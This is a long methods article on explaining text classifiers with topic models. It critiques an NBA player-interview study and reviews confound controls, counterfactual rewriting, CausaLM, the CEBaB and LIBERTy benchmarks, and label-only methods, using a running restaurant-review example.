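| Two-point distance | get, shot, ball, defense | Seems unrelated | Yes |
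| Three-point distance | game, last, night, series, loss | Seems unrelated | Yes |

By Oved and colleagues' own analysis, five of the seven topics fit their tasks. But in the conclusion they count six as intuitively related, and in the abstract they describe the topics as related to "each prediction task". They may have confused the number of related topics with the number of rising curves, which is six.

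The curves do not help separate the meaningful topics from the others. Confidence rises with both topics that seem unrelated to their tasks. The one exception to this rise is the topic for shot risk, which has the most literal connection with its task. Shot risk is the share of three-point shots, and "three" and "shot" are among the topic's top words.

The interpretations are also less secure because Oved and colleagues knew which task each topic belonged to when they made them. A blinded rater might well assign "physical", "intensity" and "attack" to fouls, and the list with "turnover" to pass risk, which is calculated from turnovers. The researchers noticed a similar overlap. Topic 23, which they link to pass risk, also correlates with predicted fouls in both networks, and they suggest that it captures physical intensity in attack and defence. That is reasonable, but it makes the topic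 less specific to either task.

The topic labeled "Joyfulness" could also plausibly reflect interviews around the All-Star Game, an exhibition match in the middle of the season, which would suit the words "star", "fan", "fun" and "enjoy". Most of the interviews come from the playoffs, but the collection clearly includes other occasions. The main topic in Chauncey Billups's interviews has "award", "thank" and "applause" among its top words, and Chris Paul's has "bowling". If the points topic marks a kind of event, the classifier may have learned that players score differently in the games that follow it. Reading the interviews with the highest shares of the topic would probably show which interpretation is right.

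### What the heat maps show

Oved and colleagues write that they need to quantify the correlations to know how well the topics explain the predictions. They present the correlations as two heat maps, one for each network, with darker colours for stronger correlations. They report no coefficients in the text, no significance tests and no measure of how well the topics together explain the predictions.

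With 267 interviews, a single correlation must be at least about 0.12 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Bonferroni correction for the 252 correlations in each heat map raises this threshold to about 0.23. Both thresholds are too low if interviews with the same player resemble one another. In the test set, a typical interview shares its speaker with about ten others. If differences between players account for half the variance in a topic's share and 30% of the variance in confidence, the variance of the correlation grows by a factor of about 1 + 10 · 0.5 · 0.3 = 2.5. The thresholds then rise to about 0.19 and 0.36.

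Oved and colleagues also don't report intervals for the confidence curves or the number of interviews behind each point, so a point at the right-hand end could represent one or two interviews. They chose each topic using the same test interviews they used to draw its curve, which makes a rising curve more likely. They don't report the number of positive predictions either, though it affects which topic is chosen for the positive class. The selection formula favours common topics when most predictions are positive and rare topics when most are negative. The two topics that seem unrelated to their tasks contain general words such as "get", "make", "think" and "game", as one would expect if most predictions on those tasks were positive and the formula had picked common topics.

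In the heat maps, BERT-A-T's correlations are visibly stronger than the LSTM's. From only these two models, the researchers conclude that better models correlate more strongly with informative topics. But for fouls and pass risk, the two networks differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, or about two interviews, so accuracy can hardly explain a large difference in their correlations.

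The real reason may be how the networks process an interview. BERT-A-T takes a weighted average over the whole interview, and topic proportions also describe the whole interview. The LSTM processes the sentences in order, often more than a hundred of them, and classifies from its final states, which may retain little from the middle. Its confidence could then correlate weakly with any description of the full text. Readers also can't check whether the strongly correlated topics are informative, because Oved and colleagues print the top words only for the seven positive class topics. They left out the others because most were "not informative".

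### Speakers and seasons

The interviews are unevenly distributed among players. LeBron James gave 122 of the 1,337 interviews, about 9%. His are also the longest on average, so they contain about 16% of the words. Five players (James, Stephen Curry, Dwyane Wade, Kevin Durant and Draymond Green) gave 29% of the interviews, which contain 44% of the words. Because LDA learns topics from words, some of the 36 topics may well reflect how these five talk or what reporters ask them.

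Comparing each player with his own mean gives some protection against a classifier that predicts by recognising the speaker. If every player were above his mean in half his games, recognising the speaker would not help at all. None of the seven printed word lists contains a player's name, which is also mildly reassuring.

For shot risk, however, the protection fails. Tim Duncan's mean shot risk is 0.01. If he took about 15 shots a game, he attempted a three-pointer in roughly one game out of seven and was below his mean in the other six. A classifier that recognised Duncan and always predicted "below" would be right about 85% of the time. Oved and colleagues found that BERT-A-T predicted shot risk much better for Duncan and other players who rarely shoot from long range, and they suggest that such players are predictable. Any topic common in these players' interviews could then correlate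 with confidence, whatever its words are about.

A similar shortcut exists for three-point distance. The study lists a mean and standard deviation of 0.0 for Kevin Garnett, Pau Gasol and Shaquille O'Neal. It counts a tie with the mean as positive, so all 87 of their interviews should have the same label. BERT-A-T was less accurate than usual on that task for players of this type, so it apparently did not learn the shortcut.

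The date of an interview is another possible confounder. In the BERT-A-T heat map, topics associated with predictions of more three-point shots are also associated with predictions of closer two-point shots. Oved and colleagues attribute this to an NBA trend of players increasingly replacing long two-point shots with three-pointers. Each player's mean covers all his games in the data, which span six seasons on average. Because of the trend, his later games will tend to be above his mean for shot risk and below it for two-point distance. A classifier that could distinguish early interviews from late ones, perhaps by the names of teammates and opponents, would produce the same pattern without any information about the player's intentions.

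An analyst with the data could test both explanations by calculating the correlations within each player's interviews and controlling for the season. The test set has only about seven interviews per player, so this would work better with predictions for all 1,337 interviews, each from a classifier not trained on that interview.

### From joyful words to an emotional state

Oved and colleagues took the idea of an "emotional state" from sports psychology, but they say they use the term "freely", without a direct match to the psychological concept. Even so, one of the contributions they list is that their results suggest a relation between emotional state and performance.

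Their university presented the idea more confidently. Technion's *Predicting In-game Actions from NBA Player Interviews* (2020) describes an interview James gave before the 2016 Finals, in which he talked about his concentration and a feeling of ease. According to Reichart, the models predicted that James's offensive performance would be better than his past averages, and he starred in the series. A classifier with 60% accuracy will make many correct predictions, so one of them is not much evidence. The example also doesn't show which part of the interview led to the prediction.

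The words "fun" and "enjoy" are doubtful evidence that a player feels joy. Oved and colleagues point out that players use interviews to promote themselves and protect their privacy, so cheerful words may reflect good manners or media training. BERT-A-T also takes the reporter's questions as input, and those may have introduced the subject of fun.

Cheerful words can also reflect a win in the previous game, because the researchers' data include interviews given after one game and before the next. In *iMiGUE-Speech* (2026), a dataset of athletes' post-match interviews, 95.4% of winners' interviews and 87.1% of losers' had positive sentiment overall. Negative sentiment is stronger evidence of the previous result than positive sentiment. If wins and losses are equally common, 74% of interviews with negative sentiment come from losers, while only 52% of those with positive sentiment come from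 winners.

Past results could still explain the correlation between topics and predictions, even though models based on the player's last three games performed poorly. A confounder needs to be linked to the topic and to the classifier's confidence, but it doesn't need to drive the player's performance. If talk about a recent win affects BERT-A-T's predictions, joyful topics can correlate with p̂ whether or not that effect makes the predictions more accurate.

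A single correlation across 36 players is also a poor test of the psychological theory behind the study, Individual Zones of Optimal Functioning, which holds that each athlete performs best at a personal level of each emotion. One player may need to be angry and another calm, so more joy should help some players and harm others. Moreover, only the points topic is clearly about emotion. The topics for fouls and pass risk are mostly about tactics and physical play, and Oved and colleagues praise the topics for capturing more than "naive sentiment or emotion".

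However, they call the topic analysis qualitative and do not present it as a statistical test. They argue that existing explanation tools score words or small changes to the input, which makes it hard to reason about abstract concepts such as a player's state of mind. A few dozen topics are few enough to examine and broad enough to suggest ideas. This is a fair defence of using the method to generate hypotheses. For example, the results suggest that talk about physical intensity raises predicted pass risk, and a researcher could test this by rewriting that part of an interview. The argument does not justify the claim that the classifier has learned an emotional state, and the group later developed a causal method for questions of this kind.

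### Later uses

No researchers outside the group appear to have published a study that repeats the whole procedure. The group's software comes with an example that uses 30 topics to study a BERT sentiment classifier on reviews of films, books, electronics and kitchen products. Nine of the topics seem to represent product types. The example shows how to run the software but does not test whether the topics explain the classifier.

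*Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* describes a related procedure. The researchers took the 1,000 screenshots for which their model predicted the highest risk and had a vision-language model describe each one. They fitted LDA and another topic model to the descriptions, with 5 to 15 topics, and graded the topics by how directly they concerned suicide or seeking help.

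This procedure has no comparison group. If 40% of the high-risk screenshots show social media, a social media topic will be prominent, but it may be just as common among low-risk screenshots. The original method avoids this problem because it uses both high-confidence and low-confidence documents. The prompt for the descriptions also included a specific request for information on crisis language and safety messages, so topics on those subjects may partly reflect the prompt.

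## Testing whether the classifier relies on a theme

Suppose the restaurant chain's analyst finds that a topic named "delivery" is more common in reviews that the classifier predicts are complaints. The analyst compares 100 reviews that are heavy in the topic with 100 that are light in it. The word "refund" appears in 80 of the heavy reviews and 20 of the light ones. The classifier responds only to that word, giving a confidence of 0.9 to every review that contains it and 0.1 to the rest.

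| Reviews | With "refund" | Without "refund" | Mean p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy in delivery | 80 reviews, p̂ = 0.9 | 20 reviews, p̂ = 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Light in delivery | 20 reviews, p̂ = 0.9 | 80 reviews, p̂ = 0.1 | 0.26 |

Mean confidence is 0.74 for the heavy reviews and 0.26 for the light ones, a difference that any heat map would show clearly. Yet within each of the two middle columns, heavy and light reviews have the same confidence. If a customer who asked for a refund had complained about cold soup instead of a late courier, p̂ would still have been 0.9.

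"Refund" is a confounder that the analyst can hold fixed because it is a single known word, but in practice the analyst first has to think of it. To find candidates, the analyst can take only the delivery-heavy reviews and list the words that best separate high-confidence reviews from low-confidence ones. Here, "refund" would top the list. But if every delivery-heavy review and no delivery-light review contained "refund", comparing existing reviews could not separate the effect of the word from that of the topic.

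Another problem arises when an analyst regresses confidence on the topic and controls for an embedding of the whole review. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that a sufficiently expressive embedding perfectly predicts the theme, so there are no reviews with the same embedding but different themes to compare. The paper's solution is to remove the information about the theme from the embedding before using it as a control.

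An overall correlation can just as easily miss a theme that the classifier does rely on. Suppose that a "time" topic covers both late deliveries and long, pleasant dinners. The topic raises confidence from 0.3 to 0.7 in delivery reviews and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 in dine-in reviews. If the four groups (delivery and dine-in reviews, with and without the topic) are equally large, mean confidence is 0.5 whether or not the topic is present. The overall correlation is therefore zero, even though the topic changes confidence by 0.4 in every review. Calculating the correlation separately for each domain reveals the effect, but only if the analyst has recorded the right domains.

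### Controls that need no new text

The simplest control is to compare each topic's correlation with the predicted class to its correlation with the true class. If reviews about delivery are more often complaints, any accurate classifier will link delivery with complaints, whatever features it uses. If the correlation is 0.40 with the predictions and 0.38 with the true labels, the heat map is probably mostly describing the reviews. If the correlation with the labels is only 0.10, the predictions follow the topic much more closely than real complaints do, so the classifier's accuracy alone can't explain the link.

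A related control is to measure the association within each true class. For example, a dataset might have 100 real complaints, 60 of them heavy in service, and 100 other reviews, 20 of them heavy in service. If a classifier gives every real complaint a 0.9 confidence of being a complaint and every other review 0.1, its mean confidence is 0.70 for service-heavy reviews and 0.37 for the rest. Within each class the difference is zero, so the overall association arises only because the classifier separates complaints from other reviews and complaints are more often heavy in service.

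This doesn't prove that the classifier ignores service. It may give 0.9 to some complaints because of remarks about the staff and to others because of remarks about the food. Restricting the comparison to one class can also create an association. If every real complaint is about either service or food, and the classifier responds only to complaints about food, then real complaints with a high service share will get low confidence.

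A third control is to train a simple bag-of-words classifier, such as a logistic regression on word counts, with the same labels. If its confidence correlates with the topics in the same way, the correlations are not evidence that the neural network has learned anything beyond word counts. The simple classifier also has one weight per word, so if "refund" has a large weight, the analyst could test whether the neural network also relies on that word.

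The last control tests whether the topics would correlate with the output of a network that has learned nothing about complaints. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this kind of test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The paper trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their maps with those from properly trained networks. It also tested networks with random weights. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods produced maps that depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data.

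*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a significance test. The researcher builds many such "null" networks, applies the same explanation method to each, and checks whether the real network's result stands out from theirs. For the topic method, the researcher could train 19 networks on differently shuffled labels and record the largest absolute topic correlation for each. If the real classifier's largest absolute correlation is higher than all 19, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

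This is a stricter test than shuffling p̂ among the documents. Shuffling breaks every link between text and confidence, but even an untrained network's output depends on the words it receives, so it can easily correlate with topics. The choice of null network also matters, because training a pretrained model such as BERT on shuffled complaint labels keeps much of what it had already learned about language, while randomising all its weights removes that too.

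*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of random-network tests depend on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, passed the paper's modified tests. The analyst should therefore run the control on the restaurant reviews instead of relying on a published result. Passing the control does not rule out confounding. The refund classifier would probably pass, because it learned to respond to "refund" from real labels.

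### Deleting a topic's words

Testing reliance directly requires changing the text and running the classifier again. The quickest change is to delete a topic's top words. *CausalSent* (2025) uses a minimal version, with a single word as the theme. It masks the word wherever it appears and adds it to the start of texts that lack it. To create an effect of known size, the paper added a word such as "artichoke" to some texts and altered some of the labels, a setting it calls "very artificial".

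Deleting several words can make a sentence ungrammatical. If "driver", "late" and "cold" are top words of the delivery topic, "The driver was late and the food was cold" becomes "The was and the food was". A network trained on complete sentences may give this fragment an unusual confidence just because it is ungrammatical. Replacing the words with neutral ones preserves the grammar but often produces nonsense. The analyst should at least compare the change in p̂ with the change after deleting the same number of similarly common words from elsewhere in the review.

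Deletion can also remove too much. If "refund" is one of the delivery topic's top words, deleting all the top words lowers mean confidence in the heavy reviews from 0.74 to 0.10, which looks like strong reliance on delivery. But deleting all of them except "refund" leaves mean confidence at 0.74, so the drop depends on deleting "refund". The analyst should therefore delete the words in small groups as well as all at once.

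Deletion can also remove too little of a theme. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), some of whom helped introduce the topic method, argue in *CausaLM* that changing a document's topic would require rewriting it completely. They note that if someone deletes a politician's name from an article, a classifier could probably still tell who the article is about. An unchanged p̂ after deletion is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the theme.

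### Rewriting reviews

Rewriting the reviews avoids broken sentences. A person or a language model edits a review according to an instruction, such as "remove the complaint about delivery and leave everything else as it is", and the analyst compares p̂ before and after the edit.

The instruction has to specify what, if anything, replaces the theme. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which compares language models' explanations of their answers with the measured effects of concepts, uses both removal and replacement. In a restaurant review, removing criticism of the staff shows whether the criticism matters, while replacing it with praise usually has a larger effect. The paper also estimates the effects of related concepts together, which helps when samples are small, assuming these effects are similar in size but not necessarily in direction. An analyst with 30 topics and only a few rewrites for each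 could do the same.

Language models make it easy to rewrite text, but they often change more than they should. A model asked to remove a complaint about delivery may also make the review shorter and more polite. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) checks every rewrite. A language model first records the value of each concept in the original text. After the rewrite, the target concept must have its new value, and no more than a set number of the other concepts may have changed. In the paper's example, the model changes the description of a food's softness, originally "mushy", and the check confirms that the food's colour is still "bright orange".

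An analyst can also check the rewritten review with the topic model. Its delivery share should be close to the share LDA assigns to a review with no delivery words, and its other topics should keep roughly the same ratios to one another. This check misses changes in tone, length and punctuation, so a person should still read a sample of the pairs.

### Measuring the effect of an ordinary edit

Even a perfect rewrite changes words as well as the theme, and a classifier may react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it gave a different answer to 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence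 that the model is sensitive to gender.

Their remedy is to make two versions of every text, one with the intended change and one with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the words. For the restaurant classifier, a simple measure for review i is

Δᵢ = |p̂(rewritten) − p̂(original)| − |p̂(paraphrased) − p̂(original)|

If removing the delivery complaint changes p̂ by an average of 0.12 and paraphrasing changes it by 0.10, only 0.02 is left to attribute to the theme. The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the removal does, because the amount of editing can itself affect the output. On one medical question, 6% of a small Llama model's answers changed when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% changed when the paraphrase altered 60%.

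The comparison can change a study's conclusions. An earlier study concluded that changes of gender and writing style affect language models' medical advice. When Yang and colleagues repeated it with matched paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of the five involved gender. But the tests used only 100 patient descriptions, so they could easily have missed small effects. Paraphrases also sometimes change the meaning, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

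They also found a clear effect when a language model decided whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. It changed the predicted profession only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did, because most predictions were far from the decision boundary. Analysts should therefore compare confidences instead of counting changed predictions, and should record the direction of the change as well as its size.

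### How CausaLM makes a network forget a concept

In 2021, Feder and colleagues considered realistic automatic rewriting infeasible, so CausaLM changes the network's internal representation of a text instead of the text itself.

Their argument against correlational explanations uses news articles about politicians. Suppose a sentiment classifier's predictions correlate with mentions of a particular politician. The classifier may be politically biased, or it may respond only to the writer's adjectives, which also depend on the politician. Comparing articles with and without the politician can't separate these explanations, because the adjectives change too.

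The method starts from BERT, which has already learned about language by predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The researchers continue this training on their own texts with two further tasks. One is to predict the treated concept, the one whose effect they want to measure. The other is to predict a control concept, a possible confounder that they want to preserve. The training minimises

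L = L(hidden words) + L(next sentence) + L(control concept) − λ · L(treated concept)

where each L on the right is a prediction error and λ sets the strength of the last term. The minus sign makes the training adversarial. A small classifier on top of BERT learns to predict the treated concept as well as it can, while BERT's own weights change so as to make that classifier fail. In practice, the program passes the small classifier's error signal back to BERT with its sign reversed. After enough training, the representation should contain little usable information about the treated concept and still contain the control concept.

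The researchers then train one task classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered version. For each test document, they sum the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities, then average these sums over the documents. If the probabilities for three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the original representation and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with the altered one, the document's effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. With two classes, a change of 0.1 in p̂ counts as 0.2 because the other class's probability also changes by 0.1.

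### What CausaLM found

For three concepts, the researchers could calculate a true effect by editing texts. They deleted the adjectives from film and product reviews, and they changed gender or race by swapping names and pronouns in synthetic sentences about people's moods. They also made versions of the data with a strong correlation between concept and label, so a classifier would learn to use the concept.

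The table compares CausaLM's estimates with two alternatives. CONEXP is a correlational estimate, the difference in average predictions between texts with and without the concept. INLP erases a concept by repeatedly finding and removing the directions in the representation that predict it, but it does not protect other concepts.

| Concept and data | True effect | CausaLM | CONEXP | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
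| Adjectives, original correlation | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| Adjectives, strong correlation | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, no correlation | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender, strong correlation | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, no correlation | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race, strong correlation | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

CausaLM comes within 0.04 of the true effect in every row, while CONEXP is usually far too low and INLP far too high. TPR-GAP, which compares accuracy within each true class, also did badly. For adjectives, it fell from 0.057 to 0.012 under a stronger correlation, although the true effect rose by 60%.

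The comparison with CONEXP is less fair than it looks because the formulas measure different things. The true effect and CausaLM's estimate take the absolute difference for each document and average them. CONEXP takes the difference between averages, so opposite effects cancel. Suppose deleting the adjectives lowers p̂ by 0.2 in half of the reviews and raises it by 0.2 in the other half, as one might expect for praise and criticism. The true effect is then 0.4 and the difference between averages is zero, which almost exactly matches the top row. CONEXP's failure there may therefore have little to do with confounding.

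Averaging absolute differences also tends to overestimate small effects. Two classifiers trained separately will disagree slightly on many reviews even if no concept has been removed, and taking absolute values prevents these disagreements from cancelling out. This may explain why CausaLM's estimate for race is 0.046 when the true effect is 0.014. Feder and colleagues defined a suitable control, a BERT trained further on the same texts without the adversarial task, but left it out of the tables that report the effects.

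The experiment with topics is the closest to the original topic method. The researchers fitted LDA with 50 topics to 10,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen products and films. For films, they selected the topic whose average share was highest in film reviews relative to other reviews, and used the topic next most associated with film reviews as the control. The adversarial task was to predict whether a review's share of the selected topic was above or below the median. They did the same for books. They had no true effects for comparison, because measuring those would have required rewriting the reviews.

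The pattern across products is plausible. In the original data, with no added correlation between the film topic and the sentiment label, the topic's estimated effect on sentiment predictions was 0.207 for film reviews, 0.185 for DVDs, 0.147 for kitchen products and 0.140 for electronics. When the researchers strengthened that correlation, the effect for film reviews rose to 0.605. Adding a second control topic changed the estimates only slightly, from 0.207 to 0.190 for film reviews in the original data.

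However, the figure for kitchen products is suspicious. The film topic makes up only 0.2% of an average kitchen review and 28% of an average film review, yet its estimated effect for kitchen products is 71% as large as for films. Part of this effect could be real, since a representation can encode that a review is not about films, but much of it may be ordinary disagreement between two separately trained classifiers.

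Some of the product topics also contain sentiment words. The film topic has "bad" among its top words, and the one marked as the book topic has "boring" and "slow". Removing such a topic removes some sentiment, which would affect a sentiment classifier whether or not it responds to the subject. The altered representation also still contained some information about the topics. A new classifier could predict gender and adjectives from it only slightly better than chance, but less information was lost about topics.

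CausaLM can estimate the effect of removing a concept, but not of changing it from one value to another. It also needs access to the classifier's training procedure, and it protects only the confounders that the user lists. The last limit is a particular problem for topics, which, as the researchers note, confound one another by design because their shares sum to one.

Other ways of editing representations also have side effects. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to work out what a language model would have written after an intervention if all the random choices had stayed the same. The paper reports that interventions aimed at gender also changed unrelated parts of the text. A classifier's output after such an edit may therefore reflect these unintended changes as well as the intended one.

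### Testing the tests

Researchers need many texts with known effects to find out which methods estimate effects well. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) was the first large collection of this kind made from natural text. The group, which included two of CausaLM's creators, started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, became negative or disappeared. This produced 15,089 texts, each rated by five people. The raters agreed with the intended change in 99% of cases.

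CEBaB is a good example of how to measure reliance. Changing the service from bad to good raised a BERT classifier's predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average, but readers' ratings by only 0.98. For food, the figures were 1.90 and 1.84. The classifier therefore seems to give service more weight than readers do, which a correlation between a topic and p̂ could not have established.

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect of each edit without seeing the edited text. A simple matching baseline did as well as or better than most of them. To predict the effect of improving the service in a review, the baseline finds another real review with good service and the same ratings for the other aspects, and uses the classifier's output for that review. For BERT, the error in the direction of the predicted effects was 0.61 for matching, 0.72 for CONEXP,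 0.78 for CausaLM and 1.00 for random guesses. CausaLM also did worse than CONEXP on the other two error measures.

This result is hard to reconcile with CausaLM's own experiments, but the test did not suit the method. The researchers had to adapt CausaLM from estimating average effects to estimating effects on single reviews. Unlike CONEXP, CausaLM also did not receive information about whether an aspect was being made positive, made negative or removed. This suggests that CausaLM's good results do not carry over to predicting the effect of a particular edit.

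CEBaB's reviews are short, and its true effects depend on how people chose to edit them. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built longer texts from explicit causal models. In their set of job applications, gender can affect education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. A program draws a value for every concept, and GPT-4o writes the text from those values, a template and a fictional author's background. To create a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, updates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and background. The other two sets are medical forum posts and interviews with nurses about workplace violence.

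The results are averages over five language models and classifiers:

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct ordering of effects (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
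| Linear erasure (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Earlier work found that counterfactuals written by language models did better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest the reason is that people wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals by editing short reviews, which a language model can imitate. In LIBERTy, changing one concept can alter several others, and a light edit does not reproduce those further changes. Matching uses texts that came from the same process as the original, so their concepts vary together realistically.

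That explanation is plausible, but it means the two benchmarks partly measure different effects. In LIBERTy, the true effect of gender includes the effect of any changes in education that follow from gender. An analyst who asks whether a classifier relies on a theme wants to change the theme and hold the rest fixed, which is closer to what CEBaB's editors did. So LIBERTy's results are not a strong reason to give up on rewriting. The best matching method also had an advantage with DeBERTa, one of the five models, probably because the method's encoder was trained in much the same way. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o.

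Neither benchmark uses LDA topics as its concepts, but CEBaB would allow a direct test of the topic method. A researcher could fit topics to the original reviews, measure each topic's association with a classifier's confidence, and check whether ranking the food, service and noise topics by that association gives the same order as ranking the edits by their effects.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the analyst has access to and how much the answer matters.

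| Resources | Test | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| An hour and the true labels | Correlations with the labels and within each class | No confounder remains within a class |
| A day of computing | A bag-of-words classifier and 19 networks trained on shuffled labels | The null networks differ from the real one only in what they learned from the labels |
| A large set of reviews | Matching reviews that differ in the theme | Matched reviews agree on everything else that affects the classifier |
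| A few hundred runs of the classifier | Deleting the topic's words, with random deletions for comparison | The classifier treats broken text much like normal text |
| A language model and a day of checking | Rewrites, with matched paraphrases for comparison | The rewrites change nothing important except the theme |
| A budget for human editors | Human rewrites, with the same comparison | The editors share the analyst's idea of the theme |
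| The training code and a list of confounders | CausaLM | The list is complete, and the retrained classifier behaves like the original |

For most analysts, the label controls followed by about 200 rewrites are the best value. CEBaB's editors received $0.25 per rewrite, so 200 human rewrites would cost about $50 at that rate, plus the cost of checking them. If the change in log-odds has a standard deviation of 1 across reviews, the 95% interval for the average effect is about ±0.14, which is narrow enough to detect a moderate effect. The analyst should choose the reviews at random from those that contain the theme, because picking those with the highest topic share would show only how the classifier treats extreme cases. If the result will affect how the chain handles complaints, it is worth having people write at least some of the rewrites, since a language model may make the same unwanted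 change in all 200.

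## Other ways to connect themes with a classifier's predictions

The topic method needs a collection of texts and the classifier's confidence for each one. Some analysts get only a label from the service they use. Others can also run the classifier on altered texts, look inside the network or train a new one. Other methods may suit these analysts better, and they are described below, starting with those that need the least from the classifier.

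### When the classifier returns only a label

Suppose the restaurant chain inherits a classifier that labels every review 0 or 1, and nobody remembers what the labels mean. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the meaning of each label using only the classifier's answers.

A language model first writes sentences around words from WordNet, a dictionary that links related words, and the classifier labels each sentence. The next step measures how stable each label is. A second network turns a sentence into a list of numbers, adds random noise and turns the result back into a sentence. The sentence's radius, α, is the largest amount of noise at which enough of the variants (70%, for example) keep the original label. Each sentence then gets a score:

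score = α + λ · (similarity to the average sentence with its label) + γ · (1 − similarity to the closest other label's average)

The sentences with the highest scores represent the label. A language model proposes short descriptions of what these sentences have in common, and another model checks how many of them imply each description.

Du and colleagues tested this method on five public classifiers. On average, 92% of newly generated sentences got the intended label. This mostly shows that the search worked, because the method prefers sentences whose variants keep their label. The descriptions are a harder test, and their quality varies. For an emotion classifier they were nearly perfect, with "joy, cheerfulness" for joy and "anger, hatred" for anger. For a spam detector, the method described spam as "irrationality, trustlessness" and ordinary messages as "brightness, cleanliness". For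 a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a language model's safety rules), it described the jailbreak label as "fulfillment, prerequisites", which doesn't make the task clear. One possible reason is that the score has no term for how much the chosen sentences differ from one another, so they may cover only part of what a label includes.

The group also examined an undocumented classifier from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Sentences with label 0 were mostly critical and those with label 1 mostly favourable, so they concluded that the classifier detects sentiment. This is probably right, although their numerical check is weak. Label 1 was most similar to "very positive" among the five known classifiers' labels, at 0.32, but it was almost as similar to "anger", at 0.28.

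Label Forensics is the better choice when an analyst has no suitable texts and doesn't know what the classifier is for. An analyst with a few thousand real reviews can learn more by running the classifier on them and reading 50 from each class. The analyst can also use topics when the classifier gives no confidences, because the difference of means between predicted classes requires only labels.

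### Putting the label into the documents

ProToMEx, the method by Georgara and colleagues, also needs only labels, but it gives them to the topic model. Suppose a ten-word review has two words from topic 14, a share of 0.2 if we ignore the prior. The classifier flags the review, so the analyst adds the word "complaint-label" three times. If LDA assigns all three copies to topic 14, the topic's share rises to 5/13, or 0.38. The share rose only because the classifier flagged the review, so a correlation between topic 14 and the predictions is partly built in.

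Georgara and colleagues tested the method on tables of features rather than text. For each predicted class, they count how often a feature's values fall in each range, and they repeat the more common ranges more often in the artificial documents. To explain a new case, they turn it and its predicted label into a document and list the topics that make up a noticeable share of it.

The first test used synthetic data with planted patterns, which are combinations of feature values that determine the label. Across nine datasets, the average similarity between patterns and recovered topics ranged from 0.62 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to about 1. Recovery got worse with more patterns. With ten features and two labels, average similarity fell from 0.82 with four patterns to 0.62 with twenty. For single cases, the similarity between the most probable relevant topic and the pattern behind the case ranged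 from 0.56 to 0.75. Comparing topics with planted patterns is a fair test only if the neural network learned those patterns, and it may have learned them only in part.

The method's clearest advantage is speed. After up to two minutes of preparation, it took about a thousandth of a second to explain each case in tests on four public datasets. LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, took roughly 20 to 30 times as long. The paper gives inconsistent figures for SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values. Its text reports a speed-up of at least 30 to 40 times, but the times in its table imply a speed-up of between about 800 and 10,000 times.

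The evidence on quality is much weaker. Georgara and colleagues checked how many of the features that SHAP ranked as influential were missing from ProToMEx's topics. They report that ProToMEx missed fewer than three in most cases on every dataset, but their own figures for the lung-cancer data show that it missed three or more in about 49 of 60 cases. On that data, SHAP counted about ten of the 15 features as influential, and ProToMEx also listed about ten. A random choice of ten features would have missed about 3.2 of the influential ones on average, while ProToMEx missed 4.0. On the wine data it missed 2.0, against 0.8 for a random choice. SHAP's ranking is not the truth, but these results hardly support the claim that the two methods give explanations of similar quality.

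The cause may be the weighting, because ProToMEx gives extra weight to values that are common within a class, even if they are just as common in the other classes. The original formula for selecting topics has a similar fault. For text, it is better to keep the labels out of the topic model. For tables, ProToMEx may still be useful to someone who needs thousands of explanations and can check a sample of them with another method.

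### Hypotheses that a language model puts into words

Some newer methods find features of texts that predict an outcome, then have a language model describe each feature in a sentence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step version called HypotheSAEs.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, which some researchers also use as a topic model, on embeddings of the texts.
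2. Predict the outcome from the features with a lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and keep the features that remain.
3. Show a language model texts that activate a feature strongly and weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. The answer is a hypothesis, such as "mentions issues related to food safety".

The method uses the outcome only in the second step, so if the analyst uses the classifier's p̂ as the outcome, the features are as independent of the classifier as LDA topics are.

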